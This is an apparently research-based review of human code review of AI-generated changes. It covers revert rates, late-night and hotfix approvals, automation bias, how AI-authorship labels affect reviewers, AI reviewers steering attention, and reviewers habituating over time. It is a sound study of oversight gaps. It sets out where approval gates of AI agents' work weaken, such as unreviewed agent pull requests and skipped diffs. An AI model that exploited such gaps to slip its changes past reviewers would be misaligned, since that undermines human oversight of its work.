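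Other results are more favourable to AI agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted, or undid, changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes. They reverted changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as human changes, and the revert rates for three other agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. Because the rate varies by agent, an auditor cannot treat AI authorship in general as a sign of later failure.

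*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a company study, came closer to testing review itself. It reasoned that if reviewers were too lenient with AI-generated code, the people who submitted it would have to fix it more often. Authors opened a bug fix within seven days of an AI-generated change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which faulty code would not explain. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.3 points (p=0.78), so people who used AI were more active overall, with no noticeable extra increase in bug fixes. The study could not match fixes to the changes they repaired, and it describes its result as only suggestive.

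Counting fixes and reverts also misses problems that nobody has acted on yet. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of quality. Most of the problems the checker flagged were poor design. Fewer were bugs, but these were often severe.

None of these studies compared how much review each AI-generated change received with its later faults. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) had already called for teams to record discussion length, reviewer effort and escaped defects. Duma and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no human review on record, so many open-source projects would have little review to measure.

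The older measures would also need new definitions. In the hotfix example, the agent is the author of the pull request, so the engineer's comment asking it to correct the code would count as discussion under the 2014 definition, although no second person had looked at the change. If she then approved the change, a simple search for self-approvals would miss it, because the log lists the agent as the author.

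## Are late-night and hotfix approvals worse?

Late-night approvals are probably a little worse than daytime ones. Hotfixes seem to get fewer reviewers, but the available studies do not show that they fail more often. Most of this evidence is indirect, because studies of late work usually record when someone wrote the code rather than when it was approved, and studies of hotfixes rarely check what broke afterwards.

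The approval at 02:13 in the earlier example was both late and urgent, but the two don't always go together. A reviewer who likes working at night may approve a routine change at 1 a.m., and a checkout page can fail at 11 a.m. and need an urgent fix. A late hour could make a review worse by making the reviewer tired. Urgency could make it worse by cutting the time spent reading, as the experiments on time pressure suggest, or by leading a team to skip tests and second opinions.

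If an audit doesn't separate hotfixes from routine changes, its results can wrongly suggest that approving code at night causes failures. Suppose 8% of a company's hotfixes and 3% of its routine changes later fail, whatever the hour of approval. If hotfixes make up 60% of night approvals and 10% of day approvals, 6% of the changes approved at night will fail, about 1.7 times the 3.5% rate for those approved by day.

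### Code committed after midnight

*Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics* (Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, 2014) provides the main evidence on late-night work. It covers the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the PostgreSQL database and the Xorg server, which draws windows on the screen.

They searched the projects' histories for commits with the word "fix" in their description. As in the Mozilla study, they used SZZ to trace each fix back to an earlier commit, which they labelled buggy. They then sorted all commits by local time of day.

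| Share of commits labelled buggy | Linux kernel | PostgreSQL | Xorg server |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 25.6% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Midnight to 4 AM | 29.4% | 26.5% | 24.1% |
| 8 AM to noon | 22.6% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Whose time the project recorded | The author's | The committer's | The author's |

The researchers chose these blocks of hours after looking at the data, which makes chance findings more likely, but the differences remained statistically significant after a correction for that. The differences are small, though. In Linux, the share of commits that needed a fix was about four percentage points higher for those made after midnight than on average, and about 70% of the night-time commits had needed no fix by the time of the study.

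The labels contain errors. The researchers checked 200 commits from each project by hand and found that 75% to 87% of the commits they had identified as fixes were fixes, and that their search had missed 27% to 36% of the real ones. Some "fixes" only adapted code to a new requirement. If these errors are equally common at all hours, they make the difference between night and day harder to see but don't create it. The percentages also aren't adjusted for commit size, and a large commit has more lines for a later fix to touch.

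For Linux and Xorg, the recorded time is when the author saved the commit on their own computer. Someone else may have reviewed and merged it days later, in the afternoon. These two projects therefore provide evidence about writing code at night, not about approving it.

PostgreSQL's process comes closer to an approval gate. Only 34 people, called committers, could add code to the shared repository, and most patches came from someone else. The community reviewed each patch on a mailing list, and the project told contributors to expect about three rounds of review. A committer then made a final check and added the patch, taking responsibility for it. The recorded time is when the committer added the patch.

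Even so, a committer who added a patch at 1 AM may have read it carefully the previous morning. Committers also added their own patches, and the project's records do not separate these from other people's, so some of the night-time rise may come from code written late at night. For the years before September 2010, the researchers inferred each committer's time zone from public information.

In PostgreSQL, the share of buggy commits was 6.7 percentage points higher at night than in the morning, a gap about as large as in the other projects. The night-time share was only 2.2 points above PostgreSQL's average, compared with 3.8 points in each of the other projects, but PostgreSQL's commits between 6 PM and 10 PM were also buggier than average, which narrowed that gap. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a late hour matters less for approving than for writing.

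Urgency does not seem to explain the pattern. The share of commits that were fixes stayed almost constant around the clock, so developers in these projects were not spending their nights mainly on fixes. That share would be much higher at night in a company whose staff work then only when something breaks.

Newer Linux developers were more active between midnight and 2 AM, and their commits were buggier in general. About 30% of commits by people with less than two years on the project needed a fix, compared with about 21% for people who had been there longer. That gap was more than twice the night-time rise, so a developer's time on the project was a better guide than the hour to whether a commit would need a fix. But the night-time rise appeared in both groups, so differences in who was working at night do not fully explain it either. Eyolfson and colleagues do not claim that the late hour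 caused the faults.

### The time of day or the length of the day?

Other projects have had different defect-prone hours. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Prechelt and Pepper of a commercial project in which the most defect-prone hour was 8 PM. *Understanding Work Rhythms in Software Development and Their Effects on Technical Performance* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues) notes that earlier results vary widely between people and between projects. Its own data, from 110 organisations, cover popularity and output rather than defects, so they cannot show whether defects depend on the hour.

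Findings about days of the week are also inconsistent. Earlier research on Eclipse and Mozilla found that Friday's commits were the buggiest. Eyolfson and colleagues found only small differences between days, and the worst day differed between projects.

Claes and colleagues suggest that both midnight and 8 PM may come at the end of a long stretch of work, when a developer wants to be finished and commits too early. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, someone who started work at 10 PM and approves a change at 02:13 may be less likely to rush than someone who started at 9 AM and approves one at 8 PM.

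Claes and colleagues also found that working late is normal for many developers. Of the 1,108 most active developers in 87 projects, two thirds kept to office hours, while the rest mostly worked from noon to midnight, including weekends. The researchers concluded that anyone who uses working times to detect stress needs a separate baseline for each person.

An auditor can compare late approvals with the reviewer's usual hours, in the reviewer's own time zone. If the colleague in the hotfix example lived eight time zones to the east, he approved the change at 10:13 a.m. local time.

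### Tired readers in radiology

Radiologists who read scans overnight are a closer comparison to code reviewers than programmers who write code at night, because they look for problems in material they did not create. A second doctor often reads the same scan later, so researchers can count what the first one missed.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review article, describes a comparison of major discrepancy rates (serious disagreements between a first report and a later reading) across shifts. For X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, the rate was 0.13% on day shifts and 0.14% overnight. For MRI scans and CT angiography, which shows blood vessels, it was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. Every difference from the day shift was statistically significant.

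Serious discrepancies rise overnight by about one per 10,000 readings in the first group and eight per 10,000 in the second, where the rate increases by about half. If errors increased more for MRI scans and angiograms because they are harder to read, a tired code reviewer may likewise cope with a simple change but miss a fault in a complicated one.

The same article gives some evidence that the length of the working day matters. Radiologists' errors came almost nine hours into a shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Another cited study, by Sammer and colleagues, found the highest rate of "learning opportunities", cases that colleagues could learn from, between 5 PM and 10 PM rather than in the middle of the night.

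Good working conditions may prevent much of the harm from night work. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* cites Patel and colleagues, who found more errors in CT readings at night, particularly late in the shift. But at the hospital in its own study, emergency reports needed correction slightly less often at night, although the difference was not significant. Night staff there wrote about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day. The hospital also limited shifts to 12 hours and gave radiologists 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after. An on-call engineer, by contrast, may have worked all day before the alarm went off.

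Huhtanen and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts (p=0.57). In 1,006 X-rays, readers missed 67 findings and reported 32 that were not there. With only 99 errors across three shifts, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. A published *Correction* adds that residents, doctors still in training, made more errors at night, but this increase was not significant either.

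A night-time error rate is hard to interpret without a daytime rate from the same place. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 144 of 993 reports (14.5%) from 21 overnight shifts. They rated 18 of the disagreements (1.8% of all reports) as major. That is roughly 8 to 13 times the overnight rates in the review article, probably because the studies defined and looked for discrepancies differently. The consultants checked no daytime reports, so the study cannot show whether the residents did worse at night. Similarly, a team that audits only its night-time approvals cannot tell whether they are worse than its daytime ones.

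Radiologists also have to write a report, which forces them to look at the scan, whereas a tired code reviewer can approve a change with one click. Tiredness could therefore do more harm in code review, because reviewers might skip reading the change altogether. Radiology provides no estimate of how often that happens.

### Who reviews a hotfix?

Few people take part in a typical hotfix. *Behind the Hot Fix* (Hanna, Elliman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 24 employees of Zühlke, an IT services company, and 136 software practitioners from other companies. Zühlke's employees said hotfixes took hours on average, while the others said days. Only 25% of questionnaire respondents said they had tools for generating hotfixes, so most of the answers probably concern fixes that people wrote.

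A later paper by several of the same researchers reported that the group handling a hotfix often consisted of a team lead and an on-call developer. If the lead helps work out the fix and then approves it, nobody independent has reviewed it. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure the quality of the reviews.

*Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) compares hotfixes with ordinary bug fixes on GitHub, using a public dataset of projects where AI agents submit pull requests alongside people. Because projects rarely label hotfixes consistently, the researchers used three small language models to classify each bug report by whether it described an urgent problem in software already in use. They then kept only fixes opened within 12 hours of the report and closed within another 24.

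The three models disagreed a great deal about what counted as urgent. The table gives the lowest and highest result among them.

| | Ordinary bug fixes | Hotfixes by people | Hotfixes by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 4,655 to 4,876 | 31 to 229 | 6 to 41 |
| Average number of reviewers | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Share that changed test files | 54% | 29% to 48% | 33% to 73% |
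| Share merged | 44% to 45% | 58% to 71% | 65% to 69% |

For people and agents together, hotfixes had 1.8 to 2.2 reviewers on average, fewer than ordinary fixes. The difference comes partly from a few ordinary fixes with many reviewers, up to 16, while no hotfix had more than five. The median was two reviewers in both groups.

The 24-hour limit, which applied only to hotfixes, also affects the comparison. A pull request that closes within a day has less time to attract reviewers than one that stays open for weeks. The limit probably raises the hotfix merge rate too, because it excludes hotfixes that were left open. People may also merge urgent fixes more often because they need them. The high merge rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers were lenient.

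The difference in testing is harder to dismiss. Fewer hotfixes than ordinary fixes changed a test file, whichever model classified them. A short fix may not need a new test if existing tests cover the code, but a hurried team may also postpone writing one. Hanna and colleagues think time pressure is a likely reason.

Agents' hotfixes had fewer reviewers than people's under all three models. The researchers suggest that reviewers may see these fixes as trivial, or that the fixes are narrower and easier to check. The second explanation fits only partly, because agents changed fewer files on average under two of the models but added more lines under all three. If a fix has only one reviewer, that person may also have asked the agent for it, in which case no one has reviewed it independently.

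These averages may also overstate the amount of human review. The minimum number of reviewers in every group is one, so the researchers appear to have left out pull requests that nobody reviewed. The researchers also did not separate human reviewers from automated ones.

The figures for agents rest on very few cases, and many of the supposed hotfixes may not have been hotfixes. Four of the researchers checked a 20% sample of the issues that the models had marked as urgent. Overall agreement between the models and the human judges was only 0.37. The judges agreed with the strictest model on every issue they checked, but it had marked only 33 issues, so the sample contained about seven. They rejected about half of the sampled issues from the model that marked the most hotfixes.

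An auditor therefore has to choose between six agent-written hotfixes that are probably genuine and 41 that include many doubtful ones. The difference in reviewers is a reason to check how a team handles its own hotfixes, but it doesn't reliably show how large the problem is.

### Do hotfixes fail more often?

*Hot Fixing in the Wild* did not follow changes after the merge, and older research gives little sign that hotfixes cause more defects than other changes. *Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 papers. One of them, by Illes-Seifert and colleagues, found that files did not gain defects when developers changed them in a hotfix, even though such changes usually get too little testing. But that study counted every change in the first 5% of the time between two releases (the first five days if releases were 100 days apart) as a hotfix, whether or not it was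 urgent.

In another paper in the review, Hassan and colleagues examined emergency updates to apps in Google's app store. Most of the updates repaired simple mistakes, and a lower share of their user reviews were negative. However, reviews cannot reveal faults that users have not noticed, such as a security hole. Emergency updates often became permanent, so a weak, hurried approval can matter long after the emergency.

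Eyolfson and colleagues found that small, targeted repairs can have a better record than other changes. The Linux project maintains "stable" versions that accept only selected fixes from the main kernel. Each fix must be tested and obviously correct, solve a single problem and change fewer than 100 lines. Of the commits that met this standard, 20.1% later needed a fix, compared with 25.8% of the others. These fixes were not necessarily urgent, and a committee chose them partly because they looked safe, so the result does not show that the rules made them safer.

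A team that compares hotfixes with other changes in its own history could easily make hotfixes look worse than they are, because many hotfixes are temporary. An engineer may switch off a broken discount code at 2 AM to get the checkout page working, and a colleague may repair the code properly the next day. If the colleague's commit is labelled "fix" and changes the engineer's lines, the SZZ method would count the hotfix as the source of a bug, even though it did what the team wanted. To avoid this error, someone has to separate planned follow-up work from repairs of new faults, either by reading the later changes or by asking the team to label them.

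### Night-time approvals of AI-generated code

None of the studies cited here measured the quality of night-time approvals of AI-generated code. *Hot Fixing in the Wild* comes closest because it counts reviewers of agents' hotfixes, but it reports neither the hour of approval nor later faults.

The older studies of commit times are even less useful when an agent writes the code. A commit at 3 AM used to mean that a person was working at that hour. An agent may commit then while the whole team is asleep, and the person who approves the change at 9 AM may be well rested but have twenty more changes waiting. If lateness matters for such a change, the relevant time is when the person reviews it.

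A useful study would record when each person approved a change, how long they had been working that day, whether the change was a hotfix, and whether it later caused a fault. It could compare each reviewer's late approvals with their daytime approvals of similar changes. But most teams have few night-time approvals, so a study of one team's log could detect only a large difference.

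## Do reviewers trust code more when AI wrote it?

Telling reviewers that AI wrote a piece of code does not seem to make them trust it more. Most say they trust it less, and in recent experiments an AI label affected how long they looked at code but not how they judged it. They may still miss more faults in AI-generated code, because it can look right when it is wrong, and experiments that put an AI label on human-written code cannot measure that effect.

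### How automation bias works

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on a system's wrong advice, such as when a reviewer approves a faulty fix because the AI agent described it as working. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not report it, such as when an AI reviewer comments only on variable names and the human reviewer then overlooks a missing password check.

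In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants performed a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong advice even though the instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on such errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They also covered complacency, in which people do not watch an automated system closely enough to notice when it fails. Complacency appeared when people had other tasks competing for their attention, as an on-call engineer does when a review request arrives in the middle of answering alarms and messages.

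According to Parasuraman and Manzey, attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. This helps explain why both problems affected experts as well as novices, since an expert cannot notice a mistake in a line of code they do not look at. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A rule telling reviewers to take extra care with AI-generated code is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

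Expertise helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

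| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the right ones rather than harm from the wrong ones. The researchers also chose how often the system would be wrong, so the results do not show how many errors a real product would cause.

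The radiologists could copy the suggested rating. A code reviewer gets less direct advice, such as the agent's description of its fix, passing tests and perhaps comments from an AI reviewer. These could have the same effect, but the medical experiment cannot show how strong it would be.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they trust code less when AI wrote it, the opposite of automation bias. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 64.9% said they start with less trust in AI-authored pull requests, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for them. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one.

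Respondents also said they rely on different evidence for AI-authored changes. 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes. They put less weight on test coverage, which is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, since one misunderstanding can produce both a wrong function and a test that confirms it. But reasoning through the critical cases takes time, and a hurried reviewer may skip it.

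*Who Pays the Review Cost?* found a similar reluctance even when a change had passed its automated tests. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept such a change without asking for more explanation. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI-generated version lower and 39 rated it higher. The AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. More experienced reviewers were about as reluctant as others.

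Project records also suggest that reviewers check AI-generated code before approving it. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI-generated code, or it may have had more problems. The figure also covers only reviews in which people commented, and many pull requests by agents have no human review on record.

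### When only the label changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI label by showing reviewers the same code with and without it. Any difference in how reviewers judge the code then comes from what they believe about its origin.

The early experiments found that reviewers were more cautious with code they thought a machine had written, or at least read it differently. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. The machine was an automated repair tool from before large language models. In 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch was machine-generated. Tang and colleagues later studied 28 students who checked and repaired code written by GitHub Copilot. When the students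 knew that an AI had written the code, they searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments.

Newer experiments have used larger groups or working professionals. For *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, a small edit responding to a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub let people accept such edits with one click. Each participant saw either simple or complex code, with the revision labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The researchers also accounted for whether the revision was correct.

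Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The AI label had no detectable effect on their decisions or on the effect of complexity. Reviewers may therefore rely on a ready-made answer when checking it is hard, whoever wrote it. If AI leads a team to submit more complicated changes, reviewers could approve more faulty code even if they trust AI no more than they trust people.

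A label could affect how reviewers read code as well as whether they accept it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. Each of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

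The eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eye rests on one point, and saccades, the jumps between them. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long jumps suggest skimming. Participants fixated on a labelled six-line passage for about 5 seconds longer (a third more) and on a labelled 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer (60% more). The label made little difference on very short passages. The average jump length did not change, so participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more closely.

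Distrust may explain only part of the extra time, because the label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched. A label without a prompt might have added less time.

The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score how many each person found, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra seconds helped. Trust may also affect what reviewers look for. In interviews, twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors from it and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend as long on a change as a sceptical one and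 still miss a serious fault.

The other 20 participants said they treated all code alike, but Khojah and colleagues saw signs in the eye-tracking data that labelled passages drew these participants' attention too. What reviewers say about how they read code, including in surveys, may therefore be inaccurate.

In a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI, the label may make even less difference. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. Each reviewed four short pieces of code, giving 1,788 reviews. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to a fictional junior ("Level 1") or senior ("Principal") engineer. A sentence in the commit message stated whether AI had helped generate the code.

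| Effect on ratings, in approximate standard deviations | Author's competence | Effectiveness of the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI use disclosed | −0.034 (p=0.481) | No detectable effect |
| Senior author instead of junior | +0.178 (p<0.001) | +0.148 (p=0.001) |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI disclosure on competence ran from −0.130 to +0.061, so the data are compatible with a small penalty or a smaller bonus. The interval excludes a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company, which would be about −0.28 on this scale. Only 41% of that company's workforce had adopted AI, and the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted it.

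The engineers also rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior person had supposedly written it. This bias could also affect reviews of AI-generated changes, because a person usually requests them. If a team lead asks an agent for a fix at night, an on-call colleague may approve it quickly out of trust in the lead. An auditor who compares only AI-written and human-written changes would miss this bias.

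The finding that disclosing AI use had no effect is less certain than the number of participants suggests. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each person had noticed the disclosure, and people who missed it could not react to it. Some clearly did notice, since 28 of the 238 optional written responses about code with disclosed AI use mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code. The disclosure also presented AI as a human author's assistant, so the result may not hold for a pull request that an agent wrote alone. Finally, the researchers measured ratings and the number of comments, not the share of bugs each engineer caught.

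### Code that looks right and is wrong

Labeling code as AI-written can affect a reviewer only through what the reviewer believes about AI. The code itself could also affect the review, even if nobody knew where it came from, because an AI system may make mistakes that are harder to see than a person's, or write such tidy code that the reviewer stops looking for mistakes.

Reviewers can catch fewer faults in AI-generated code even if the AI label itself has no effect. Suppose they catch 60% of the faults in human-written code but only 45% of those in AI-generated code, whatever the label says. An experiment that puts AI labels on human-written code would find that they catch 60% with or without the label. This would correctly show that the label has no effect, but it would not show that AI-generated code is equally safe to review, because the experiment tested only human-written code.

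The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that AI-generated code is harder to review. He points out that programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can usefully change it, but a reviewer can approve an AI-generated change that has passed its tests while wrongly believing that they understand it. People often overestimate how well they can explain how things work, from can openers to nuclear power plants, and Spinellis thinks the same may be true of algorithms and software design.

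Spinellis also argues that human mistakes have many causes, such as slips, overload or a misread specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing most of them. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text before it, so its code tends to look plausible even when it is faulty. He bases this argument on psychology and on how the models work, and does not test it on reviewers. Some developers in the eye-tracking study held a similar view, and one expected that AI-generated code might pass the tests and linters and still be logically wrong.

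*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) provides some experimental evidence from 86 Python programmers who judged AI-generated assertions. An assertion is a statement in a program about what should be true at that point, for example that an account balance is never negative. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

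Anyone who tends to accept what they are shown will produce this pattern, because accepting is right for correct assertions and wrong for incorrect ones. The lower figure matters more for an approval gate, which exists to stop faulty changes. The similar confidence is also a problem, because a reviewer who feels sure has no reason to ask for a second opinion. However, the reported comparison is between correct and incorrect AI output, so it does not show whether programmers would have spotted a person's mistakes more easily. Assertions are also much shorter than most pull requests.

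People who use AI to write code can be overconfident too. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. If the person who requested a change has missed a fault this way, their assurance that the code is safe may mislead the reviewer.

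To separate the effect of the code from that of the label, researchers would need both AI-generated and human-written changes, each shown to some reviewers with an AI label and to others without one. Every change would have to contain known faults made by its original author, whether AI or human, because planting the same faults in both kinds of code would remove the difference the researchers were looking for. The changes would also have to match in size and difficulty, since complexity alone can make reviewers accept more mistakes.

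### How an AI review steers the human one

AI also reviews code, commenting on a change before a person reads it. The human reviewer then starts with a list of possible problems, which could save work or draw attention away from anything not on it.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 participants, all but one of whom were working as professional developers at the time. The participants did 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 program versions. Each program came with no review, a review by ChatGPT Plus, or a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had compiled that list themselves but told participants it was automatically generated. Participants could keep, change or delete the comments and add their own.

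On average, participants kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Many of those issues may have been valid, so this figure does not measure automation bias. The places where participants looked for problems are better evidence of influence. Developers who started from an automated review mostly stayed with the places it had already mentioned, while those who started without one commented on widely varying parts of a program.

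Participants who were given ChatGPT's review reported more low-severity issues than those who worked without help, but no more high-severity ones. Finding more minor issues does little to improve an approval gate if serious faults still get through. The experiment does not show that the AI review caused people to miss serious faults they would otherwise have found, but it included too few reviews to rule out a modest drop in detection.

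The automated reviews did not save time either. Even with the complete list, participants had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. They were no more confident in their final reviews, which suggests that they did not just leave the reviewing to the AI. GPT-4, which produced these reviews, is now old, and a current model would probably find more serious faults. But participants focused on the listed places even when the list included every planted issue, so better AI reviews may not make people look elsewhere.

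People accept AI comments less readily in some settings. In the project records analyzed in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. This is compatible with the 89%, because keeping a comment in a review takes almost no effort, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing the code. Someone can also ignore most of an AI reviewer's suggestions and still let them determine which parts of the code to read.

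An AI review that finds nothing is more worrying for an approval gate. In the hotfix example, a colleague who opens the pull request at 02:11 might see fourteen changed lines, passing tests and a note that the AI reviewer has no comments. That note could lead him to skip the diff, which would be an error of omission if the AI had missed a fault. Tufano and colleagues studied reviews that raised issues, so they did not measure how people respond when the AI raises none.

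An AI review also affects how useful a second check is. The testing experiments suggest that two people working separately can catch different faults. A human who reads only the places an AI has flagged can judge those places but is unlikely to find what the AI missed. The admission log would show two reviews in either case.

### Why short experiments cannot settle daily behaviour

Participants in the eye-tracking study knew that a device was recording their gaze, and a researcher sat in the room facing away from them. Being watched could have hidden an effect of the AI label by making participants read all the code carefully. It would not by itself create a difference between labelled and unlabelled code, because the equipment was the same for both.

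Occasional carelessness is also hard to detect in a small experiment. Suppose reviewers normally approve 5% of AI-labelled changes and 2% of other changes without reading them. The 32 participants in the eye-tracking study reviewed 64 files with labels and 64 without. Even if they had behaved as they do at work, they would have skipped about three labelled files and one unlabelled file, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a team that merges thousands of AI-generated changes a year, the same difference in rates would mean dozens of extra unread changes.

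Experiments also tend to remove the reasons people skip reviews. The Microsoft engineers had no customers waiting, and they had to rate each piece of code before moving on. Still, some left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review. The reviews also took place in dedicated sessions, while Parasuraman and Manzey associate complacency with doing several tasks at once.

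Participants also had no history with the supposed AI. CodeForgeAI did not exist, and the Microsoft disclosure did not name a tool. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. At work, a reviewer may see an agent get dozens of changes right before it makes a serious mistake, and that experience could weaken the initial distrust that most reviewers report.

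## Do reviewers relax as they approve more AI-generated changes?

Reviewers approve AI-generated changes more often as they gain experience with them. In the main study, the approval rate rose by six or seven percentage points, but this does not establish that reviewers were reading less carefully. Better code, better requests to the AI agents or longer queues could also explain the rise. The clearest evidence that attention fades with repetition comes from a related task, in which developers approve individual commands before an agent runs them.

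Short label experiments cannot answer this question, so a researcher has to follow the same reviewers for months.

### 400 reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Habituation at the Gate* using AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five AI coding agents submitted to GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. These people had submitted 11,429 reviews in total.

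The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. This compares reviewers with themselves, so the approval rate cannot rise just because more lenient people joined later. The researchers also sorted the reviews into deciles, ten groups running from reviewers' first reviews to their latest.

| Measure | Early | Late | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
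| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last decile |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last decile |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last decile |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last decile |
| Median review latency | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

The rise in approvals is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The median reviewer had 17 reviews, or eight or nine in each half, so a rise of 6.7 percentage points amounts to little more than half an extra approval, which is too small to detect in one person's record.

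Also, the approval rate is the share of reviews that were approvals, which can differ from the share of changes that reviewers accepted. On GitHub, a review can approve a change, request changes or only comment, and about 61% of the reviews in the first decile only commented. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of one in three. If the reviewer comments only once before approving the next pull request, the rate for that one is one in two, although the reviewer accepted both.

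The 14.5-point gap between the first and last deciles mostly reflects the same gradual trend as the 6.7 points, but measured from one end to the other. The gap may also depend on how the researchers formed the deciles. Everyone contributed to every decile if the researchers divided each person's own history into ten parts. But if they grouped reviews by their place in each person's sequence, with everyone's hundredth review in a late group, the late deciles would contain only the busiest reviewers, who may have been more lenient from the start.

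*Habituation at the Gate* does not make clear whether its deciles divide each reviewer's own history. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, reports nearly identical figures and describes deciles within each reviewer's history, but it covers only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The comparison of halves avoids the problem and includes all 400 reviewers, so it is the safer figure. When every reviewer counts equally, the rise is 6.1 points.

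### The comparison with human-written changes

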